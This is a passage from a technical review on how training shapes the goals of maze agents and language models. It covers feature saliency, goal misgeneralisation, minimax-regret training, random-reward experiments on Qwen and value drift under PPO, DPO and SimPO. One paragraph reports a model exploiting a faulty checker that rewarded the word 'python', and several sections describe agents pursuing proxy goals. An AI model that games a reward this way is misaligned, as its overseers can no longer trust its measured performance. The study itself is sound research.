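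Entries off the diagonal of $S$ let training on one feature affect another. If the upper right entry is 0.5 instead of 0, an agent trained until it values a red, non-cross object at 1 will also value crosses at 0.8, though it has never seen a cross. Brown and Young call this feature confusion.

Training on an object with features $\phi$ changes the value of another object with features $\phi'$ in proportion to $\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi$, so the table $SS^{T}$ is easier to interpret than $S$. Its diagonal entries are the features' learning rates, and its off-diagonal entries describe how similarly the network treats each pair of features. In the fitted table, the learning rate is 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Because the agents experienced only one kind of reward, this table pairs features with each other instead of pairing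 cues with outcomes, as the table for Garcia and Koelling's rats did.

The fitted numbers can be put through the same calculation. In the table below, all values start at zero and each stage continues until its goal is worth 1. (The fitted model starts slightly below zero, which makes the agent a little reluctant to pursue anything.)

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
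| Red cross | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents. In the third row, blue and diamond keep most of their value through the second stage. The last two rows have the same two goals in opposite orders, and the cross shape ends up worth more than twice as much when it comes first.

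### How well the model predicts

All agents share the same $S$, $\tau$ and starting value, which together contain 57 fitted numbers. Since Brown and Young fitted these numbers to the agents' behaviour, a good fit to the same agents proves little. For a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. They measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also ran this test on simplified versions of the model.

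| Model, fitted to one-stage agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.202 |
| Has no links between features | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.378 |

The full model's error is about half that of guessing. The model was fitted without data from two-stage agents, so the saliencies it estimated from single goals must carry over to later training. The version that uses only the last stage does much worse, which confirms that an agent's earlier goals still affect its choices.

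Ignoring the order makes surprisingly little difference to the model, even though order clearly affects some agents. This may be partly due to the choice of goals. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common, where order hardly mattered, and eight trained on the same object twice. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the effect of order.

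Fitted to all 298 agents, the model predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties, almost as good as the 89.73% from the Elo scores. Excluding episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the model's accuracy is 79.03%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the Elo result. This is still impressive, because the model uses only an agent's training history, without the hundreds of the agent's own choices that go into the Elo scores.

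Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show why that matters. Averaging over many agents should smooth out the quirks of individual runs, but the 96 two-stage agents all started from the same 12 first-stage agents, so a quirk in one of those could appear in eight others. Among the one-stage agents without distractors, the claim that crosses are the most salient shape is based on only three training runs. Brown and Young also used one type of network and one learning rule throughout, so the saliency table describes that learner in that maze and might be different for another network.

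### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

Langosco's agents seemed to follow colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. Both sets of agents used convolutional networks, which process images by detecting small patterns across the picture, and a learning rule called PPO.

The fitted saliencies resolve part of the conflict, because they show that shape beats colour only on average in Brown and Young's mazes. Red and blue both have higher learning rates than diamond, so an experimenter who tested only red diamonds would have concluded that these networks prefer colour, while one who tested only red crosses would have concluded that they prefer shape. A gem and a diagonal line are just one pair of shapes, and there is no reason to expect results from them to hold for shapes in general.

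The background may also matter. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black backgrounds, a red object appears only in the red grid. The floor of Brown and Young's mazes can't have been black, because their agents learned to find black objects. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as a dark cross in the green grid. An agent could then recognise crosses of either colour through that one grid, which would favour shape. Neither paper tests this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a grey background removed the difference between red and green lines. Against grey, every line is visible in all three grids.

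Experiments with labelled images are also a reason not to assume a general rule. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then mixed up the features to see which one each network had used. Three very different architectures all relied on colour, two of them almost completely, and the result held across ten sets of starting weights. Scimeca and colleagues argue that a rule based on colour has a shorter description than one based on shape, and that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar preference for simple cues, and suggests that networks settle on whichever cue they can learn in fewer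 rounds of training.

Brown and Young, by contrast, cite earlier studies in which convolutional networks classified objects by shape more than colour. Those studies don't establish a general preference for shape either. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape. Networks trained on a large collection of photographs had a strong bias towards texture, from 57% to 83% depending on the architecture.

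A network's architecture affects what it learns first, but "colour" and "shape" are too broad to describe the effect. The useful quantity is the saliency of a specific feature for a given learner and kind of picture.

### Position as a goal

An agent can also learn to value a place. Langosco and colleagues trained one to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions generalised better, but they still used position as a guide unless the region was quite large.

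*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes its goal well.

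Three distances helped predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the path length from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Together they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even among mazes with equally long paths. Path length determines how soon the agent gets its reward, whereas straight-line distance only affects how close the cheese looks, so the cheese seems to attract the agent more when it looks close. Alexander Turner, who worked on this study, had proposed with Pope that human values also depend on the situation.

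Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 grids of activity about halfway through it tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these 11 grids with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one grid often sent the agent towards a spot with no cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner, so the corner still influenced where the agent went.

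Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on levels of the game CoinRun that always had a coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which forecasts future reward. After training, the critic's forecast was highest beside the wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 tests. So the critic's values, in the technical sense of forecast reward, were highest beside the wall, while the actor's behaviour showed that it had learned to value moving right.

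An agent may also develop a preference for position before it learns the intended goal. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a small grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top left region and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase.

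Elliott and colleagues had predicted such stages from a theory of an idealised learner, which trades performance against simplicity. After $n$ episodes, this learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of roughly

$$n \times \text{regret} + \lambda \ln n$$

where regret is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible, and $\lambda$ measures the policy's complexity. Suppose heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, while heading for the cheese has no regret but a complexity of 40. After 1,000 episodes the totals are about 169 and 276, so the corner wins. After 10,000 they are about 1,092 and 368, and the cheese wins. The switch comes at around 2,300 episodes. In the experiment, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose at each change of phase, as the theory predicts. Real training differs from the idealised learner in many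 ways, though, and this was one simple environment.

The theory also explains why Langosco's first agent kept going to the corner. The cheese was always there in training. Going to the corner therefore had no regret, so further training did not push the agent to learn anything more complicated.

### Training that looks for the agent's mistakes

A designer who wants the agent to pursue the cheese can add training mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if these mazes are too rare, an agent that always goes to the corner can still score well enough for training to leave it unchanged.

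Their remedy is to change the training objective to minimising the agent's greatest regret, so the method is called minimax regret. A second procedure, called the adversary, searches for mazes where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on them. A corner-seeking agent has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

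Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 in every maze the adversary could have chosen, and therefore on average over any mixture of them. This bound holds no matter how rare the distinguishing mazes were in the original training set or which goal the learner found easier.

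Regret is a better target here than low reward. An adversary that looked for low reward might choose mazes with no route to the cheese, where even a perfect agent would fail. Regret in those mazes is zero, because no agent could do better.

Practical methods only approximate the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one stores mazes that have produced high regret and trains on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also makes small changes to these mazes to find new ones. In the task with cheese in the corner, both methods led to the intended goal when only 1% of the original mazes were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. Given the exact best possible reward for each maze, the more advanced method succeeded in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

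Usually nobody can calculate the best possible reward exactly, so the method estimates it from the agent's best result so far. This worked badly in a task where the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes usually had more chests than keys, and agents learned to collect every key they could find. The mazes that could distinguish this goal from opening chests had many keys and few chests, and agents rarely did well in them by chance. The method therefore underestimated both the best possible reward and the regret, and the adversary passed over the mazes it should have chosen. Ordinary training did better on this task than the more advanced method.

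The guarantee also covers only the mazes the adversary can produce, and assumes the reward is correct in all of them. An adversary could teach Langosco's agent to prefer lines to yellow objects only if the maze generator could draw red lines and yellow gems. The designer would also have to decide in advance that the line was the goal and the colour was incidental.

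## Language models that improve when rewarded at random

Most of the maze agents began with random weights, so their goals had to come from the reward, the mazes and the way the networks learned. A language model, however, has already been trained on trillions of words when reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can see how much this starting state contributes by removing all information from the reward and observing what training still does.

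In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba built for mathematics. The model answered each training problem 16 times, and a simulated coin flip gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, whether or not it was right. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, the model's score rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

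Other odd rewards also raised the score, by 24.1 points when the researchers rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong solution and by 13.8 when they rewarded any answer in the requested format. But random rewards did little for models from Meta's Llama family or the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family, and some of these models got worse. Correct rewards still helped OLMo. Every model received the same problems and the same kind of coin flips, so the difference must come from the models.

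### A habit of writing code

Before training with random rewards, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote a prediction of the output. Of its answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. During the training, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

If the model's accuracy with code and its accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised its score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain. Some of the rest may come from other useful habits, such as repeating itself less.

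Shao and colleagues also made Qwen begin every answer by saying it would use Python, which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. A fine-tuned version of OLMo already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time when it did and 40% when it didn't. A training process that strengthened whatever a model already tended to do would therefore help Qwen but not this version of OLMo. It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen a habit.

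### How random rewards can favour likely answers

Shao and colleagues used a learning rule called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. Each answer receives a reward $r_i$.
3. The procedure compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. The result is the answer's advantage: $$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$ Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.
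4. An update makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

When rewards are random, if most rewarded answers are correct, so are most penalised ones, and on average the two effects cancel. The fact that many rewarded answers happen to be correct therefore does not by itself explain why random rewards help.

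Clipping can upset this balance. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping discourages it from moving too far from the model that wrote them. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 20%, each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximises, where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage has any effect.

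Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common. Clipping therefore tends to pull a token back when its probability has moved too far in either direction. The exception is a token that was very likely to begin with:

| Original probability | Clipping resists a fall below | Clipping resists a rise above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | no limit |

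A probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it to 108%. A one-fifth limit on rises therefore has no effect on tokens that start above about 83%, though they are still protected against large falls. Over many updates, these tokens should tend to gain at the expense of less likely ones. This would make Qwen, which usually writes code, write it even more often.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a problem without language, where a learner chose between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO made the learner favour whichever action had been more likely at the start, but the basic policy gradient method did not. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Two algorithms designed to follow the true gradient left its score roughly flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

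When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, though results varied widely between seeds and some runs still did well. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model and found that it often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped part of an update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part is random and largely cancels out over many updates, while a small consistent bias adds up. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total could exceed that of the random part after about 300 updates.

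Clipping did make the model's answers more predictable, as the explanation implies. But predictable answers aren't always better, since a model can settle on a bad method. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper. The evidence suggests that clipping can push a model towards its existing habits, but it isn't necessary for a gain, since some runs succeeded without it.

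### Memorised problems and stronger models

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a test released after the model, it completed none of the problems exactly.

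If random rewards mainly help a model to recall answers, the gains should be smaller on problems it has not seen, and Shao and colleagues' results fit this. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which was too recent to be in the training data, no reward that ignored the correct answers raised the score by more than 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete a fifth of the truncated 2024 problems but none of those from 2025.

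Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, did not reliably improve with random rewards, and quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers.

They also found that Qwen's base model did much worse when its prompt contained a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the original gain from training only brought the model back to the score it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardised results.

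Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength on the training problems matters most. A version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Shao and colleagues had seen the smaller model improve, but more slowly. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped making meaningful progress, while the imitation-trained Llama and a larger model, QwQ-32B, still improved. The Llama result can't rule out contamination, though, because Chen and colleagues report signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the original Llama and the model it imitated.

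Their theory is that random rewards do less damage in a strong model. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so a very weak model loses just as little. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, a smaller share of the loss comes from cases where rewards for wrong answers outnumber missed rewards for correct ones. But the expected loss always equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The calculation helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

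### The same answers and the same coin flips

In all these experiments, each model trained on its own answers, so a better model also had better training material. This makes it hard to tell whether a model improved because of the answers it trained on or because of how it responded to training.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the two. They took two checkpoints, or saved copies, of the same 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens, only about 0.13% more, at the start of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected text.

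Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint answer a set of arithmetic word problems and saved the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using a coin flip to decide the reward for each answer. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same rewards. The training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small number of added ones, and the added weights started out identical in both checkpoints. The researchers repeated this 16 times, with 500 updates each time, and tested the models on problems they had kept out of training.

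| Answers written by | Learner | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. Both learners had the same architecture, learning rule, training material and rewards, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The better quality of a strong model's own answers can't explain the difference, because each pair of learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward. The experiment is a large-scale version of changing only the starting weights in the two-weight learner.

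The answers also mattered, since both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's answers. Replacing only the learner in the first row adds 3.9 points to the mean gain, and replacing only the answers adds 2.3. Replacing both adds 13.1, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects.

These averages hide large differences between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5. The other fifteen runs gained about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 0.2 for the earlier checkpoint without its best run. The results with the later checkpoint's answers are more convincing because, even without the best run in each group, the later checkpoint gained about 11.7 points on average and the earlier one about 2.3.

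### Why random updates affect models differently

A set of random pushes can average zero and still move a model a long way, just as someone who takes steps in random directions rarely ends up back at the start. Mao and colleagues show that, before clipping, the average update $g$ is zero but its spread depends on the model. When a model with weights $\theta$ writes $G$ answers to a prompt $x$ and fair coin flips set the rewards,

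$$\mathbb{E}[g] = 0, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(g) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\, F(\theta; x)$$

The matrix $F$ measures how much small changes to the weights affect the probabilities of the model's own answers. Updates tend to be largest in the directions where these probabilities are most sensitive. The starting model and the prompt therefore influence which behaviours are likely to change, even though the coin flips contain no information about either. The formula doesn't predict whether the changes will make the model better or worse.

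Mao and colleagues also tested the role of the prompt by replacing the arithmetic questions with random tokens. Some prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, while others contained only random tokens. The researchers trained a checkpoint from later in mid-training with random rewards, using 32 seeds for each kind of prompt, and then tested it on real arithmetic problems.

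The checkpoint started at 20.5%. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every recorded score without it was between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted the kind of reasoning the model needed in the test, which gave random updates a chance to strengthen that reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. But the instruction also specified the layout of the answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of formatting.

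Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far and how readily further training can improve a model from its current state. It depends on the training methods, the information available and the amount of training. Formally, it is the highest expected score that any permitted method can achieve within a fixed budget. A model's current score can be a poor guide to its reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but when the researchers rewarded correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

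They also followed reachability through OLMo-2's development:

| Checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |

After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the mean gain from random rewards rose to 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The effect did not last, and only three of 12 mid-training checkpoints had a mean gain of more than 10 points. The mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in the OLMo models they tested.

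Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems from templates, so the models probably weren't just recalling memorised answers. But OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar word problems, so the later checkpoint had already been trained on the method. Wu and colleagues' new problems were long calculations, not word problems, and Qwen may have had less training on problems like these. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

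A theory of random rewards has to explain what makes a higher score easier to reach in some models than in others, since reachability isn't itself a mechanism. Clipping, memorised answers and practised skills could each be the cause in a particular model.

### From skills to values

These experiments measure how well a model solves problems. A model that writes more Python after training has not necessarily come to value Python, and its aims may not have changed. The results show that a model's starting state affects which skills training brings out, but they are only indirect evidence about which goals it acquires.

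In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a faulty checker rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", even if it was wrong. The trained model solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. In a series of such experiments, the damage depended partly on how often the model had produced the rewarded feature before training. Whether the model learned to exploit the error therefore depended on both the reward and the model's starting state. Nobody tested whether the model would seek out the word "python" when it had a real choice.

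To track values, Mao and colleagues' experiment would need training data in which two features always occur together. For example, the stored answers could be shopping recommendations in which the cheapest product is also the least polluting. Two checkpoints would train on the same recommendations, with the same rewards for choosing that product. The test would then offer a cheap, polluting product and an expensive, clean one. If one checkpoint favoured low prices and the other favoured low pollution, they would have acquired different values from the same rewards.

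The researchers would also have to measure each checkpoint's choices before training, because the reward could not have produced a difference that already existed. They would need to check that both models could identify which product was cheaper and which was cleaner. Otherwise, a model that could not identify the cleaner product would look like one that gave pollution no weight. A comparison group trained with random rewards would show how much the choices drift when the reward carries no information. The experiment would need many seeds, because a single run can account for almost all of an average gain. It should also include both tasks where the model spends a budget and tasks where it only gives advice.

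Such an experiment would show how the starting state affects what a model comes to value, but it would not show that the bias is built in, because the two checkpoints would differ only in their earlier training. To look for a built-in bias, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining on the same text with a different architecture or learning rule, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Changing only the algorithm in the final stage of training takes much less, and researchers have already done this with models trained on the same human preferences.

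## Language models given the same preferences by different algorithms

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one language model on the same pairs of answers with three different algorithms. On immigration, one algorithm hardly changed the opinions the model expressed, while another changed them a great deal. They concluded that different algorithms lead to different values even with the same preference data. However, other settings varied along with the algorithm, so the results don't show that the algorithm alone caused the difference.

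The researchers used Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion, starting from versions that had only been pretrained. To track the models' opinions, they took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging these estimates over a topic's 50 questions gives three numbers that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

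If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ after $t$ training steps, the drift magnitude between steps $t$ and $t'$ is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

Drift time is the share of training steps a stance takes to come within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means a stance gained 38 percentage points and had nearly reached its peak after 9% of training.

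### Opinions from ordinary training data

Those two figures are for neutral answers on immigration when the smaller Llama model went through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, became only 0.01 more neutral and 0.15 more supportive. These changes reflect the data, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so any opinions the models pick up are a side effect.

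Preference optimisation usually came next and changed the model's opinions much less than fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. With UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the algorithm. They found that the two answers in a pair usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in things like length and tone. The model can learn little from such pairs about which opinion to express, so it mostly keeps the opinions it acquired in fine-tuning.

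### Opposed answers and three algorithms

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that did differ in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, they had another model write one answer in favour and one against. They labelled the supporting answer as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as better in the other. They then trained copies of each fine-tuned model on both versions with three algorithms.

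The table shows how far the smaller Llama model's stances on immigration moved after it had been fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Algorithm | Labels favour | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Opposition | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Opposition | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
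| SimPO | Opposition | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the learning rule that trained the maze agents. For language models, it starts by training a separate reward model to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. The language model then writes its own answers, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

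where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from the reference model's. The larger $\beta$ is, the more each move costs.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible policy for the objective above has a simple form:

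$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Turning this equation round expresses the reward in terms of the policy. They then assumed that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards. This gives a loss that training can minimise directly on the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

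Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $\Delta$ is zero at the start and grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Simple preference optimisation, introduced in *SimPO* (2024), also drops the reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

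where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target for how far the preferred answer should be ahead.

### How much the formulas explain

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL term, which penalises any move away from the reference model. But DPO's loss is derived from the same objective, including the penalty. With unlimited training and a reward model that fits the preferences perfectly, PPO and DPO would reach the same policy for a given $\beta$. PPO's penalty was also weaker, with a $\beta$ of 0.05 compared with 0.1 for DPO. The penalty alone can't explain why PPO changed the model so much less than DPO did.

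The source of the training answers may matter more. PPO can only reward answers that the model itself writes, and after training on WildChat, most of the model's answers on immigration were neutral. The reward model was trained on pairs in which one answer supported immigration and the other opposed it, so it may have had little basis for ranking one neutral answer above another. DPO trains directly on those supporting and opposing answers, including ones the model would almost never produce.

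Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. They argue that DPO pushes hardest when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. This does not follow from the DPO formula. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. $\Delta$ is zero at the start, so every pair begins with a weight of one half, however likely its preferred answer is.

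The starting probabilities matter for a simpler reason. In a model with three possible answers and one adjustable score for each, DPO raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, whichever of the two is labeled as preferred. Training could continue until the preferred answer's odds relative to the third, neutral answer are eight times their starting value, and the rejected answer's are one eighth of theirs.

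| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Labels favour support | 79% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Labels favour opposition | 3% | 60% | 37% |

The two sets of labels push equally hard, but support gains 49 points and opposition only 32, because opposition was so rare to begin with. More training would take opposition close to 100%. The real model got nearly that far on abortion, where labels favouring opposition raised the opposing stance by 0.90 and labels favouring support raised the supporting stance by 0.84. The model's earlier stance can therefore slow DPO, but it doesn't always stop it partway.

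Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest effect to its target margin, saying that the training signal fades quickly once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. With their settings of $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a pair has a weight of 0.62 when its answers have the same average log probability per token, and 0.5 when the preferred answer reaches the target, so the signal has hardly faded by then. The drift also barely changed when they varied $\gamma$ over a wide range, which suggests that the margin was not the main cause.

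SimPO's results also complicate the explanation that ordinary preference data change a model's stances so little because the paired answers differ little in stance. Training with SimPO on UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, raised support for climate action by 0.27, while training on the deliberately opposed answers, with labels favouring support, raised it by 0.24. Since ordinary data moved the model just as far for this algorithm and topic, the small difference between paired answers can't be the only thing that limits drift.

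### Which way β works in DPO

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues write that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model in PPO, whereas a smaller $\beta$ does so in DPO. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes DPO the same way.

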